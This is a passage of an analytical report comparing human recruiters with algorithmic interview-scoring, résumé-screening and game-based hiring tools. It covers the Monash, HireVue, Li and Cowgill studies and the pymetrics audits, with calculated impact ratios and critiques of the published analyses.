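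Researchers could also test the raters by asking them to judge the same lesson plan or written feedback under different teachers' names. Because the work is identical, a gap in ratings between the names would show bias. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence that bias is absent, since supervisors who know a teacher may judge differently from raters reading a document.

The ratings also leave out everyone the organisation didn't hire, about 59% of the applicants. If interviewers had held Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black teachers they hired would tend to be unusually good, and a rating gap among those hired would understate the supervisors' bias. A lower standard would have the opposite effect. Researchers would need to know how the interviewers chose whom to hire before applying the rating gap to all applicants.

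The most direct test would be to hire a random sample of the applicants whom only the adjusted model selects and another of those whom only the unadjusted model selects, then compare their later work using measures that don't depend on a supervisor's opinion. If the first sample did as well or better, the adjustment would have corrected an error. If it did clearly worse, the employer would know how much performance it was giving up for a smaller gap between demographic groups.

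Developers can fix some errors at their source without this trade-off. Automatic transcription is less accurate for Black speakers and people with accents, according to Hickman and colleagues. Correcting the transcripts could both narrow a gap between groups and raise validity, because an employer learns nothing useful about an applicant from a mistranscribed answer.

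## Do algorithms score interviews more evenly than human raters?

Even after developers narrow the gaps in a model's scores, it may score interviews more or less evenly than recruiters do. To compare them, researchers need people and an algorithm to score the same interviews. Avery and colleagues, economists at Monash University and elsewhere, have run the most direct test of this kind. In their experiment, recruiters gave men slightly higher scores than women, while a commercial tool gave women clearly higher scores than men.

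### The Monash experiment

From April 2024 the team advertised three real technology jobs in the United States: programmer, web designer and content creator. It received 3,296 applications and invited 2,535 applicants to an asynchronous interview. The scoring comparison covers the 1,019 who completed it. They had up to two minutes to answer each of five questions, on topics such as how they had pursued a difficult goal or coped with stress.

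Four experienced evaluators from an international recruitment firm watched or listened to the recordings and scored each answer for communication and one other competency, such as adaptability or composure. They did not know they were in an experiment or that a tool was scoring the same candidates. All four scored a random sample of 100 interviews, and their scores correlated at 0.66.

The tool applied the same scoring guide to transcripts alone, without the candidate's face, voice, résumé or recorded sex. Its developer had trained it on more than 125,000 interviews, each rated by two or three people. The tool is probably HireVue's. Avery and colleagues don't name the developer, but they thank Joshua Liff of HireVue, and their description of the model closely matches the one Liff and colleagues published. It is a specialised model fitted to human ratings, so the results may not hold for newer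 tools in which a general language model marks answers from written instructions.

### Gaps that changed direction

The recruiters scored women 0.11 standard deviations below men, while the tool scored them 0.25 above. The recruiters scored under-represented minorities 0.14 standard deviations below White and Asian candidates, while the tool scored them 0.19 above. Almost everyone in the minority group was Black or Hispanic. Avery and colleagues grouped Asian candidates with White ones because Asian workers are well represented in technology.

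Moving from recruiters to the tool raised women's scores relative to men's by 0.34 and minorities' relative to others' by 0.33, both far larger changes than chance would explain. The 0.34 is the sum of two differences, because recruiters scored men 0.15 higher than the tool did and women 0.19 lower. The paper overstates the difference for men by describing the full 0.34 as the amount by which recruiters rated them higher than the tool did.

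It is less certain that the gaps grew. The recruiters' gap between men and women could itself be due to chance (p = 0.078). A rough calculation from the published results gives an increase of 0.14 in that gap, plus or minus about 0.21, and an increase of 0.05 in the gap for minorities, with a similar margin of error. The tool therefore scored no more evenly than the recruiters on either comparison, and it may have scored less evenly.

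Differences in candidates' backgrounds may explain part of why the tool scored women higher than men. Before any controls, women led by 0.19 points on the five-point scale. When the team controlled for factors such as education, experience and the job applied for, the lead fell to about 0.10 points and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. The lead for minorities barely changed, from 0.14 to 0.12 points.

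### What the shortlists would look like

Men made up 59% of the candidates. They would have made up 62.9% of the shortlist if the employer had shortlisted the recruiters' top quarter, and 48.1% if it had shortlisted the tool's top quarter. The next table gives approximate selection rates and impact ratios, calculated for this report from the published figures.

| Shortlist | Men | Women | Impact ratio | White and Asian | Minority | Impact ratio |
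|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' top quarter | 27% | 23% | 0.84 (women lower) | 26% | 24% | 0.91 (minorities lower) |
| Tool's top quarter | 19% | 30% | 0.65 (men lower) | 22% | 27% | 0.80 (White and Asian lower) |
| Tool's top tenth | 7% | 13% | 0.51 (men lower) | 8% | 12% | 0.66 (White and Asian lower) |

The recruiters' shortlist passes the usual US test, but the tool's fails it, with men as the disadvantaged group. The tool's ratio of 0.65 is statistically significant (z ≈ 3.9), whereas the recruiters' 0.84 is not (z ≈ 1.6). US law protects men as well as women, so an employer using the tool's shortlist might have to show that the scores are valid for the job. The ratio of 0.80 for White and Asian candidates is borderline. Avery and colleagues give slightly different minority shares in their text and table, and the figures in the text would raise the ratio to 0.83.

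An auditor using New York City's median-based method might miss the gap between men and women. If the tool's scores follow bell curves, about 56% of women and 46% of men would score above the overall median, a ratio of 0.82.

The paper also compares the top tenth of each ranking, where men have 62.9% of the places with recruiters and 42.2% with the tool. This comparison is misleading because so many candidates shared the recruiters' highest scores that the cut-offs for the top tenth and the top quarter fell at the same point. The paper's regressions imply that the recruiters' "top 10%" contained about 25% of the candidates, while the tool's contained about 10%. A stricter list would normally show a wider gender gap. The top-quarter lists are close enough in size for a fair comparison.

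### HireVue's trained raters

Liff and colleagues compared human raters with HireVue's models on 15 competencies and found almost no average gap between demographic groups for either. The average d was −0.02 for the raters and −0.01 for the models, with negative values meaning that women, older applicants or ethnic minorities scored lower. Gaps in opposite directions can cancel out in these averages, so the next table shows each group separately. Its figures are simple averages across the 15 competencies, calculated here from the published results. The "size" columns ignore the direction of each gap.

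| Comparison | Raters, average gap | Raters, average size | Models, average gap | Models, average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian with white | −0.08 | 0.09 | −0.04 | 0.05 |
| Black with white | +0.02 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Hispanic with white | −0.04 | 0.08 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| Women with men | −0.02 | 0.05 | +0.02 | 0.02 |
| Aged 40 or over with younger | −0.03 | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

Chance explains much of why the raters' gaps look larger than the models' when the direction of each gap is ignored. For a typical competency, the raters scored about 400 Black and 800 white applicants. With samples of that size, the average gap would be about 0.05 even if the groups did equally well. The models scored many thousands of people in each group, so chance adds only about 0.01 to their average gap.

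The models did slightly worse than the raters for Black applicants. They scored Black applicants below white ones on 14 of the 15 competencies, while the raters' gaps went in both directions. On composure, for example, the raters scored Black applicants 0.05 higher than white applicants, and the model scored them 0.13 lower. Liff and colleagues describe the models' gaps as comparable to or lower than the raters' on every competency, but on composure the model's gap was larger. Most of the models' gaps are very small. If a tenth of the higher-scoring group passes, a gap of 0.05 gives an impact ratio of about 0.91, but a gap of 0.13 gives about 0.79.

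The raters and the models also scored different sets of interviews. On adaptability, the raters scored 1,449 white applicants and the model scored 23,952. Some of the differences between raters and models may therefore be due to differences between the applicants. HireVue used software to guess applicants' groups, as in the study of applicants for teaching posts, so the true gaps between groups were probably somewhat wider for both raters and models.

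The models scored men and women more evenly than the raters did on competencies that people associate with one sex. The raters scored women 0.15 below men on drive for results and 0.08 above them on compassion, though only the first gap is statistically significant. The models' gaps were 0.01 and zero. *Gendered competencies and gender composition* (Merritt, Ryan and colleagues, 2024) separately compares human and algorithmic evaluators on such competencies. Three of its five authors also worked on HireVue's study of the 15 competencies.

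Average results are also a poor guide to what happens at a particular employer. Liff and colleagues report group gaps at four organisations where applicants stated their own race and sex. At a manufacturer hiring maintenance workers, the model for safety and compliance scored Black applicants 0.20 below white applicants. At two of the other organisations, Black applicants scored about 0.10 above white applicants. Women scored below men at three of the four, by 0.09 to 0.14. No one rated these interviews by hand, so it is unclear whether human raters would have produced the same differences.

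### Why trained raters may be hard to beat

The gap between Black and white applicants was much smaller in scores from HireVue's raters than in earlier studies of structured interviews, where it averaged 0.23. One likely reason is the raters' training and scoring method. The 30 raters had little previous experience, but HireVue gave them an introductory session of up to two hours and then at least an hour of practice on each competency. They scored one competency at a time, watching one applicant's answer to a single question before moving on to another applicant. At least two people, including one man and one woman, rated every answer.

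The recruiters in the Monash experiment instead scored all five of a candidate's answers in a row, which gave a first impression more chance to affect later scores. Their scores for the first answer correlated at more than 0.80 with their scores for each later answer. For the tool, these correlations were between 0.49 and 0.56. Avery and colleagues interpret the recruiters' pattern as anchoring, in which an early judgement pulls later ones towards it. Alternatively, the recruiters may have been responding to something constant throughout the recording, such as the candidate's voice or confidence.

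An employer could copy HireVue's procedure without buying a model, by giving each rater a single question to score across many candidates. But Liff and colleagues estimate that an employer with 25,000 applicants a year would spend about 12,500 hours rating their interviews, at half an hour each. The main argument for using the algorithm at such an employer is that it produces scores much like those of careful raters, at a volume they can't handle.

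### Why the recruiters and the tool disagreed

The Monash recruiters and the tool ranked candidates quite differently: their scores correlated at 0.43, compared with 0.66 between one recruiter and another. Liff and colleagues report a higher average correlation, 0.66, between their models and the averaged ratings of their own trained raters. In the Monash experiment, the tool therefore did not simply reproduce the recruiters' judgements, and several differences between the two could explain the reversed gaps.

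The recruiters heard the candidates' voices and saw many of their faces, while the tool had only their words. If the recruiters reacted to accents or appearance, hiding these might have removed the gaps without any algorithm. We can't tell how much of the change came from this, because recruiters never scored the transcripts. A 2021 study by Brandon Booth and others, cited by Liff and colleagues, suggests that it could matter, since group differences increased when models of video interviews included nonverbal behaviour. This finding was one of HireVue's reasons for using text alone.

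The recruiters may also have been unfamiliar with the candidates' culture and accents. All the applicants lived in the United States, but a graph of the recruiters' scores by time of day is labelled "IST", which probably stands for India Standard Time. If the recruiters were in India, they would be a realistic baseline for a company that sends its screening abroad, but less so for managers interviewing people in their own country. There were only four recruiters, so one person's habits could strongly affect the results.

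A study in two countries gives some evidence that interview scores depend on the rater. Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues (2022), in *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring*, recruited people with experience in human resources, 926 in the United States and 1,133 in India. Each rated three interviews from a set of 100 with Indian candidates, supplied by the assessment company Aspiring Minds, and said how likely they would be to hire each candidate. In both countries, raters who trusted their feelings more when making decisions gave higher scores. Raters with stronger patriotic feelings gave lower scores only in the American group, for whom the candidates were foreign.

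The study is less convincing on whether an algorithm corrects such habits. Teodorescu and colleagues subtracted each rater's score from the machine's score and tested which of the rater's traits predicted the difference. Traits that raised human scores reduced the difference, which the team took as a sign that the machine corrects for human bias. But the machine gives a candidate the same score whoever the rater is, so any trait that raises the rater's score by one point must lower the difference by one point, even if the machine is badly biased.

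The difference between machine and human scores was larger for men when raters saw video than when they only heard audio. The study defines a larger difference as a lower human score relative to the machine's, so the result suggests that raters favoured men less on video, although the team concluded that video may make people favour men. The two scores also measured different things. The machine's score was the average of positive emotion, composure and engagement, based partly on facial expressions, whereas the raters judged whether they would hire the person.

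Teodorescu and colleagues did find one pattern that resembles the Monash result. They set a cut-off that rejected the lowest-scoring third of candidates and used the human ratings as the standard. Among candidates whom the raters would have passed, the machine passed a larger share of women than of men. This held for raters in both countries, whether they worked from text, audio or video. But the sample had only about 50 candidates of each sex, and two of the five authors worked for Aspiring Minds, which could review the paper before publication.

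The way the tool was developed may also have caused the reversal. If the tool is HireVue's, its developers probably penalised score gaps between groups when they fitted the model. Such a penalty narrows the gaps among the applicants used for development but doesn't guarantee the same result among others. The women who completed the Monash interviews may also have given better answers than the men, and a fair scorer would then have rated them higher. Later job outcomes are a partial check on that explanation.

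### Which scores predicted later employment?

A year after the candidates applied, Avery and colleagues found LinkedIn profiles for about 80% of them. They recorded whether each person had changed job or role, whether those who had been unemployed had found work, and how senior each person's latest job was.

The tool predicted these outcomes better than the recruiters did, but neither predicted them well. About 44% of candidates had a new job or role. Candidates whose tool score was one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have one, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The tool's scores explained 2.0% of the variation in this outcome and the recruiters' scores explained 0.6% (correlations of about 0.14 and 0.08). When the team put both scores in the same model, the recruiters' scores added almost nothing, though the difference between the two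 was significant only at the 10% level.

The results for other outcomes were similar. Among candidates who had been unemployed, the increase was 7.9 points for the tool and 1.2 for the recruiters. For holding a senior job, the increase was 6.1 points for the tool, while the recruiters' figure was slightly negative. Seniority is the weakest of the three measures because it partly reflects the career a candidate already had. When the team controlled for experience and similar factors, the tool's figure for seniority fell to roughly 3.6 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level. A separate program that scored the candidates' résumés predicted new jobs nearly as well as the interview tool, at 5.1 points. Résumé and interview scores together explained 3.0% of the variation.

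Avery and colleagues suggest that inconsistency made the recruiters less accurate. Their scores drifted upwards over the working day, and later scores predicted new jobs less well. Nearly half of their scores also fell between 3 and 4, which made candidates hard to tell apart. But disagreement between recruiters explains little of the difference in accuracy. Recruiters' scores correlated with one another at 0.66, so averaging four recruiters' scores for every candidate would raise the correlation with new jobs only from about 0.08 to 0.09, well below the tool's 0.14.

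Finding a new job is also an imperfect measure of how well someone would do it, because the job may be a step down and other employers' prejudices affect who gets one. Some of those employers may have used the same tool, since more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used the platform. If so, the scores would partly predict later hiring decisions that were themselves based on the tool.

Liff and colleagues have data on job performance but no human scores for comparison. Their models' average correlation of 0.24 with performance at five organisations is lower than the 0.32 that earlier research found for human-rated structured interviews, before any statistical corrections. The two figures come from different candidates and jobs, so they don't contradict the Monash result. But they suggest that a tool that predicts job changes better than four recruiters may not predict performance better than good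 interviewers.

The employment data can also help test for predictive bias. Avery and colleagues found that the tool's scores were about equally predictive for men and women, and for minorities and others. This doesn't show whether people with the same score had the same chance of finding a job. The published regressions imply that, at the average tool score, men were about 6 percentage points more likely than women to have a new job or role. Minority candidates were about 3 points less likely to have one than White and Asian candidates with the same score.

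These differences are consistent with the tool overrating women and minorities, but each has a margin of error of roughly 7 points. Discrimination by the employers who made the later decisions could also explain them. The data therefore don't show whether the tool corrected the recruiters' mistakes or introduced new ones.

### Who completed the interview

An employer that adopts a scoring tool often changes the interview format as well, and in the Monash experiment the format had a large effect on how many applicants continued. Researchers randomly assigned applicants to one of three next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of those invited to a live Zoom interview, 68% took part, and of those invited to an asynchronous interview, 40% completed it.

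The live interview is a fairer comparison than clicking a link, which takes almost no effort. Many more people still dropped out of the asynchronous format, including strong applicants. Among those in the top quarter by résumé score, 70% completed the live interview and 40% completed the asynchronous one. The live group contained only 94 people, so its figures are less certain.

The use of AI was probably not the main deterrent. The team told some applicants that an AI would score their recording and others that the hiring team would. The AI group's completion rate was about 3 percentage points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Asking for video instead of audio lowered completion by 6 percentage points.

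To find out why people dropped out, Avery and colleagues showed invitations to 606 people with relevant skills who said they would apply for the jobs. Those who saw the asynchronous invitation thought the employer had invited 35% of applicants, compared with 21% for the live interview, so they expected more competition. They also rated the process less fair, at 6.6 out of 10 compared with 7.8. People who expected more competition or thought the process less fair said they were less likely to complete the interview. An employer might therefore reduce dropout by inviting fewer applicants and telling them so.

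In the group that only had to confirm their interest, women and men continued at about the same rate. In the asynchronous group, women's completion rate was 5.1 percentage points lower than men's. Compared with the confirmation group, women's rate fell about 7 points more than men's, a difference just short of significance at the 5% level (p = 0.055). The team found no similar pattern by race.

An employer's process starts with the invitation, so the difference in completion changes the impact ratios. The published figures imply that about 43.6% of invited men and 38.5% of invited women completed the asynchronous interview. For every 1,000 men and 1,000 women invited, the recruiters' top quarter would contain about 119 men and 88 women, and the tool's would contain about 84 men and 114 women. The impact ratio is then about 0.74 in both cases, with women selected at the lower rate by the recruiters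 and men by the tool.

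## Do résumé-screening algorithms choose more diverse shortlists than recruiters?

Recruiters reject most applicants at the résumé stage, so an algorithm that takes over this stage can greatly change who gets interviewed. The results so far are mixed. At one large company, a standard algorithm would have cut the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic by more than half, while another algorithm trained on the same records would have more than doubled it.

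### An algorithm trained on past job offers

The algorithm in Cowgill's experiment on software engineers learned from several hundred thousand earlier applications for the same job, spanning four years. The developers turned the résumés into more than a million variables covering education, employers, skills and how often each word appeared, then used standard methods to discard most of them. They trained the algorithm to predict whether an applicant had received a job offer, so applicants whom recruiters had rejected without an interview counted as failures, just like those who had failed the interview.

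Cowgill reports that the model increased the hiring of women, racial minorities, graduates of less prestigious colleges, and people without a referral or previous experience, although a model trained this way might be expected to copy the recruiters' prejudices. Candidates whom only the algorithm chose were 14% more likely to pass the interview and 18% more likely to accept an offer than those whom the algorithm and the screeners both chose. Once hired, they were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive, measured by the lines of code they added and deleted each day.

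There is much less evidence on diversity than on quality. The 2020 draft gives no selection rates by race or sex, so readers can't calculate an impact ratio or tell how large the gain in diversity was. The experiment also only added interviews, so it can't show how diversity would change at an employer with a fixed number of interviews.

Cowgill also found that a simple formula with a few variables could recover 70% to 90% of the productivity benefit. The recruiters' main mistake was apparently to give the wrong weight to a few facts on the résumé, although finding the right weights may have required the larger model.

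### How inconsistent recruiters can help a model

Cowgill attributes the gain to recruiters' inconsistency. An unusual candidate may get an interview because the recruiter is in a good mood or because the application happens to go to a more lenient colleague. The records then include how a few unusual candidates performed, and a model can learn from these cases even if the recruiters don't.

An invented example based on Cowgill's model shows when this works. A recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. Candidate A comes from a group the recruiter favours and has a 30% chance of passing. Candidate B comes from a group the recruiter is biased against and has a 60% chance. The recruiter picks B in a share q of cases. Because the records count everyone without an offer as a failure, the success rates in the training data are:

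A's apparent success rate = (1 − q) × 30%

B's apparent success rate = q × 60%

The model then always chooses the type of candidate with the higher apparent rate.

| How often the recruiter picks B | A's apparent rate | B's apparent rate | Model's choice | Pass rate with the recruiter | Pass rate with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 12% | Always A | 36% | 30% |
| 30% | 21% | 18% | Always A | 39% | 30% |
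| 40% | 18% | 24% | Always B | 42% | 60% |

The model switches to choosing B when the recruiter picks B a third of the time. Below that rate, the model makes matters worse, because it rejects the B candidates whom the recruiter would occasionally have interviewed.

This mechanism is a weak safeguard for fairness. If A and B were equally good, the model would choose A every time unless the recruiter already picked B at least half the time. It therefore helps only candidates who are clearly better than the ones the recruiter favours. The interviewers also have to judge fairly. If they wrongly fail half of the B candidates who deserve to pass, B's pass rate falls to 30%, and the model will never choose B while the recruiter still prefers A, however inconsistently. The recruiter's exceptions must also be random. If the recruiter interviewed only B candidates with some strength that the records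 don't show, the model would overrate the other B candidates.

Recruiters can be inconsistent. At the company Li and colleagues studied, a fairly lenient screener (at the 75th percentile) passed 50% more applicants than a fairly strict one (at the 25th), after allowing for differences in the jobs. Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, warns that experts who are too consistent may provide worse training data. This problem arises when experts decide whose results anyone gets to see, so it is less of a concern when raters score every candidate, as HireVue's do.

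Cowgill's model also shows why an algorithm's weights are a poor guide to its effect. If an algorithm deducts 5 points for lack of experience, but recruiters have in effect been deducting 15, switching to the algorithm helps inexperienced applicants. In the experiment, the weight on a trait often had the opposite sign to the algorithm's effect on applicants with that trait.

### Giving uncertain candidates a chance

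Li and colleagues trained their algorithms only on applicants whom the company had interviewed, so a rejection by a recruiter did not count as a failure. Their data cover 88,666 applications from 2016 to early 2019, and recruiters rejected about 95% of them at the résumé stage. Both algorithms were trained to predict whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview, rather than whether a recruiter would select the applicant for one. The team then had each algorithm choose from the 39,947 applications that arrived from 2018 onwards, selecting as many people as the recruiters had.

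The standard model chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other, an exploring model, added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is high when an applicant's combination of education, experience and other features is rare in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 30% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 25% with an uncertainty of 8 points. The standard model ranks the first higher. The exploring model adds a bonus of about twice the uncertainty, which gives scores of about 34 and 41, so it ranks the second higher. As the model gets data on how similar applicants turn out, the uncertainty and the bonus shrink.

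Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13% of the pool. The impact ratios in the table are calculated from the published shares, with Black and Hispanic applicants counted as one group.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Share the company would hire | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% | 0.60 (Black and Hispanic) |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% | 0.22 (Black and Hispanic) |
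| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% | 0.40 (Asian) |
| Exploring model without data on race or sex | 14% | Slightly below 27% | 0.73 (white) |

All four shortlists fail the four-fifths rule. The exploring model's shortlist has the most Black and Hispanic applicants, but the model selects Asian applicants at only 40% of the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. Li and colleagues accurately describe the result as an increase in diversity, but that doesn't mean selection rates became more equal.

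Women made up 41% of the standard model's choices and 38% of the exploring model's, compared with 34% of the recruiters', which was about their share of applicants. The standard model's impact ratio for men (their selection rate divided by women's) is therefore about 0.75. The same algorithm can raise one under-represented group's share of the shortlist while lowering another's.

The standard model may have selected so few Black and Hispanic applicants because it had few successful examples to learn from. Over the whole period, the company hired only about 530 people, and fewer than 5% of them were Black or Hispanic.

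The exploring model's share of 24.3% is also not a realistic target for most US employers, because that version used each applicant's race and sex in the scoring. Without those data the share was 14%, still higher than the recruiters' 9.4%. The effect on Asian applicants reversed, and their share of those chosen rose from 43% to 63%. When the model had data on race, it treated being Asian as a common feature and gave those applicants a smaller bonus. Without those data, many of the same applicants counted as unusual because of their education and work history.

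### How much better were the algorithms' choices?

The hiring rates of 32% and 27% are estimates based on similar applicants who had interviews. Li and colleagues gave more weight to those whose résumés recruiters would usually have rejected. For example, if people with a certain kind of résumé had a 5% chance of an interview, each one interviewed counted as 20 applicants.

Hiring outcomes among the interviewed applicants support the same conclusion. The team ranked these applicants with the standard model and with a model of the recruiters' preferences, then compared the two top halves. The company hired 17% of those who were only in the standard model's top half and 7% of those who were only in the recruiter model's top half.

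The comparison that relies least on assumptions about unrecorded qualities gives a smaller advantage. It covers borderline applicants, who got an interview only because their application went to a lenient screener. Among them, the company hired 8.5% of those with high scores from the standard model and 5.6% of those with low scores, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 4.5% of the high scorers were Black or Hispanic, compared with 13.9% of the low scorers. For the exploring model, 9.8% of high scorers and 6.9% of low scorers were Black or Hispanic, a difference that could also be due to chance. The borderline cases are therefore clearer evidence that the standard model reduces diversity than that the exploring model increases it.

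The simulation may also exaggerate how much the exploring model would favour unusual applicants in practice. The model could learn only from people whom both it and the recruiters had selected. If it chose 50 theatre graduates and the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it would learn five results instead of 50. It would therefore stay uncertain about theatre graduates for longer and keep giving them a large bonus. Even so, the share of Black and Hispanic applicants it selected did not fall noticeably over the 16 months. It would have fallen if their results had been weaker than the model expected.

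Being hired is also only a rough measure of an applicant's quality. The team had performance ratings for just 180 employees, and those whom recruiters would have been most likely to interview were less likely to get a top rating. There is therefore no sign that recruiters were passing over applicants who were likely to be hired to find better workers.

### A test with group gaps that did not reduce minority hiring

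*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) shows that one group can score lower than another on a hiring test without the test reducing that group's share of hires. Autor and Scarborough studied a US retailer whose 1,363 stores introduced a computerised personality test over the year from June 1999. Until then, store managers had relied on a paper form and an informal interview. The 100-item test measured conscientiousness, agreeableness and extraversion. Managers saw each applicant's result as a percentile and a colour, and the company strongly discouraged them from hiring anyone in the lowest quarter.

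Black applicants scored 0.19 standard deviations below white applicants on the test, and Hispanic applicants 0.12 below. If stores had hired everyone above a cut-off that a tenth of white applicants passed, the impact ratio for Black applicants would have been about 0.71. But the racial mix of new employees did not measurably change. Employees hired with the test stayed in the job 10% to 12% longer. The gain was about 23 days for both Black and white employees and 13 days for Hispanic employees, a difference that could be due to chance.

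Autor and Scarborough explain this by comparing the test with the interviews that managers were already using. If managers using interviews already hired Black and white applicants at different rates, a test with a similar gap gave them no new information about the groups. It only helped them pick more reliable people within each group. Minority hiring would have fallen if the test had disadvantaged minority applicants more than the interviews did, and risen if it had disadvantaged them less.

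The two researchers conclude that both the interviews and the test were probably unbiased, but this conclusion relies on a simulation and on using length of employment to measure productivity. The hiring result needs fewer assumptions because stores adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare stores that had it with stores that did not yet. But they had no records of who applied before the test arrived, so a change in the applicants could have hidden a change in how managers treated them. Scarborough worked for the company that owned the test's supplier.

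An audit of this test alone would have found a gap but missed that hiring stayed the same. The result may not apply to tools that replace a manager's judgement, since these managers still interviewed applicants and made the final decision.

### AI scores and women in technology recruitment

*Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, 2024) reports two experiments on hiring for a web-developer job, which tested whether AI changes who applies and how people judge the applicants. The AI tool scored typed answers to interview questions, so the results bear only indirectly on résumé screening.

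In the first experiment, the team told some of the 726 applicants that AI would evaluate their answers and told the rest that a hiring team would. With AI, the share of women who completed the application rose from 52% to 69%, and the share of men fell from 60% to 48%. Men made up 76% of the initial applicants, so the change brought the pool closer to balance. Women's share of completed applications was 29% with AI and 22% without, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). In a separate survey of technology workers, women were 12 percentage points more likely to expect bias from human evaluators than from AI, which may explain the change in completion rates.

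In the second experiment, about 500 people working in technology each rated two men and two women from 0 to 100, using the candidates' answers and a short profile. When evaluators saw first names, they scored women 2.9 points (0.15 standard deviations) lower than men. The gap disappeared when they did not see names, and was 1.1 points when they saw both the names and the AI scores, which were similar for men and women.

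The evaluators clearly used the AI scores. Their average rating fell from 73 to 56, probably because the AI's own average was only 31. The scores may not have reduced bias, because a rough calculation from the published regressions shows that the difference between the gaps with and without AI scores could easily be due to chance. An employer could also have removed the gap by hiding names, without buying a tool.

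On its website, the vendor Sapia.ai presents a 36% reduction in the gender gap as the overall result of both experiments (*How AI recruitment reduces gender bias in traditionally male-dominated workplaces*). The paper reports that figure only for the gap in completing the application.

### Matching systems and language models

Many employers use matching systems or language models trained by other companies, and the evidence on these is less favourable. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, compared recruiters with AI matching on a real recruitment platform. Recruiters who searched the CV database produced lists that were fairer by gender than the AI's, and more deliberation made them fairer still. Combining recruiters and AI produced the fairest lists. Kaya works for Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company. The study covers only gender, but it contradicts the general claim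 that AI selects candidates more fairly than recruiters do.

Two name-swap tests of language models gave opposite results on gender but broadly consistent results on race for male applicants. In the 2025 experiment described by VoxDev, leading models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men. Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds* reports that tools favoured names that sound white or male.

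The same bias can look large or small depending on how a study compares candidates. Suppose a model gives a résumé 82 points under a man's name and 81 under a woman's. If the employer interviews everyone who scores above 75, the name makes no difference. If the model has to choose between the two, it picks the man every time. A researcher who averages the scores will report a one-point gap, while one who counts the model's choices will report that it always picks men.

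The ranking method can't easily explain a change in which group is favoured, but differences in the model, the job or the instructions could. A model that associates engineering with men and nursing with women would favour men in a test on engineering jobs and women in a test on nursing jobs. Instructions to consider diversity might also change which group the model favours. Researchers could find out which of these matters by running the same résumés through several models and changing one thing at a time.

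In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people screened résumés alongside simulated AI with built-in racial preferences, so the experiment doesn't measure the bias of any real product. Kaya and Bogers' study is more useful here because it compares recruiters with a working system. Results for language models also become outdated quickly. The experiment VoxDev describes predates today's leading models, which may treat names differently.

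### Training targets and selection rules

Li and colleagues trained both models on the same target, so the selection rule explains why Black and Hispanic applicants made up 4% of one model's selections and 24% of the other's. A gap remained when the team changed the target from being hired to receiving an offer. Black and Hispanic applicants then made up about 1% of the standard model's selections and 15% of the exploring model's.

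The team also added a quota to the standard model so that its choices roughly matched the racial mix of the applicants. The company would have hired only about 10% of the people this version chose, no better than the recruiters' result. The quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to take about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch, however many strong ones it contained. The exploring model could take more from some batches and fewer from others.

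What a model is trained to predict still matters. Some developers train a model to predict whom recruiters will interview, and others count everyone who never had an interview as a failure. Both methods use the recruiter's decision as a measure of the applicant's quality, and Li and colleagues cite research by Rambachan and Roth showing that they tend to produce more bias against racial minorities. The company in Cowgill's experiment used the second method and still reportedly hired more minority candidates, but by Cowgill's account that depended on how inconsistent its recruiters had been, and another employer can't count on the same inconsistency. Training only on people who had interviews avoids this problem, but Li and colleagues' standard model was trained that way and still chose far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did.

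For a US employer, the most promising of these approaches is the exploring model without data on race or sex. In the simulation, it selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters did, and the company would have hired more than twice as many of the model's choices as of the recruiters'. But Li and colleagues found no reports of firms using this type of algorithm for hiring.

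## Does passing a bias audit show that a tool is fair in use?

Few employers have the staff to test a screening tool themselves, so many rely on an audit, in which an outside party checks the tool for bias and publishes an opinion. The best evidence on how much buyers can learn from such an opinion comes from Pymetrics, which makes game-based assessments. Its software passed an audit by university researchers in 2020 and another by an auditing firm, for New York City's law, in 2023. Another university team then obtained four years of the tool's recommendations, which show adverse impact on Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions with enough data to check.

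### How pymetrics tested its models

In a white paper on removing bias, pymetrics (2023) told employers that it debiases every algorithm to comply with US rules. It added that "unlike their biased human counterparts, at least the AI can be corrected". Nearly all the evidence on pymetrics concerns the first claim, which is about impact ratios, rather than the second, which is about how AI compares with human judgement.

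Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe the company's test:

1. The software fits a model that tells the client's best performers apart from other players, using 64 measurements from 12 core games.
2. The model scores a separate reference set of players, usually more than 10,000 people who have stated their race and sex, with each group equally represented.
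3. The software calculates each group's pass rate with the cut-off at the 50th percentile and again at the 70th.
4. If any impact ratio is below 0.8, a data scientist looks for another combination of measurements. If none passes, the company doesn't release a model.

### What the 2020 audit covered

The auditors, computer scientists at Northeastern University, examined the code behind seven models that pymetrics had built for clients. They also had the data for one of the seven. The code calculated the impact ratios correctly and did not use race or sex as inputs. The auditors then posed as a dishonest client and fed the software manipulated employee data. Every time, the software either flagged the biased model or found a version that passed.

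The one weak point the auditors found was that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from releasing a model without checking it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.

The only model that could be tested with data met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. This doesn't show whether it would meet the rule for an employer that takes only the top tenth of applicants.

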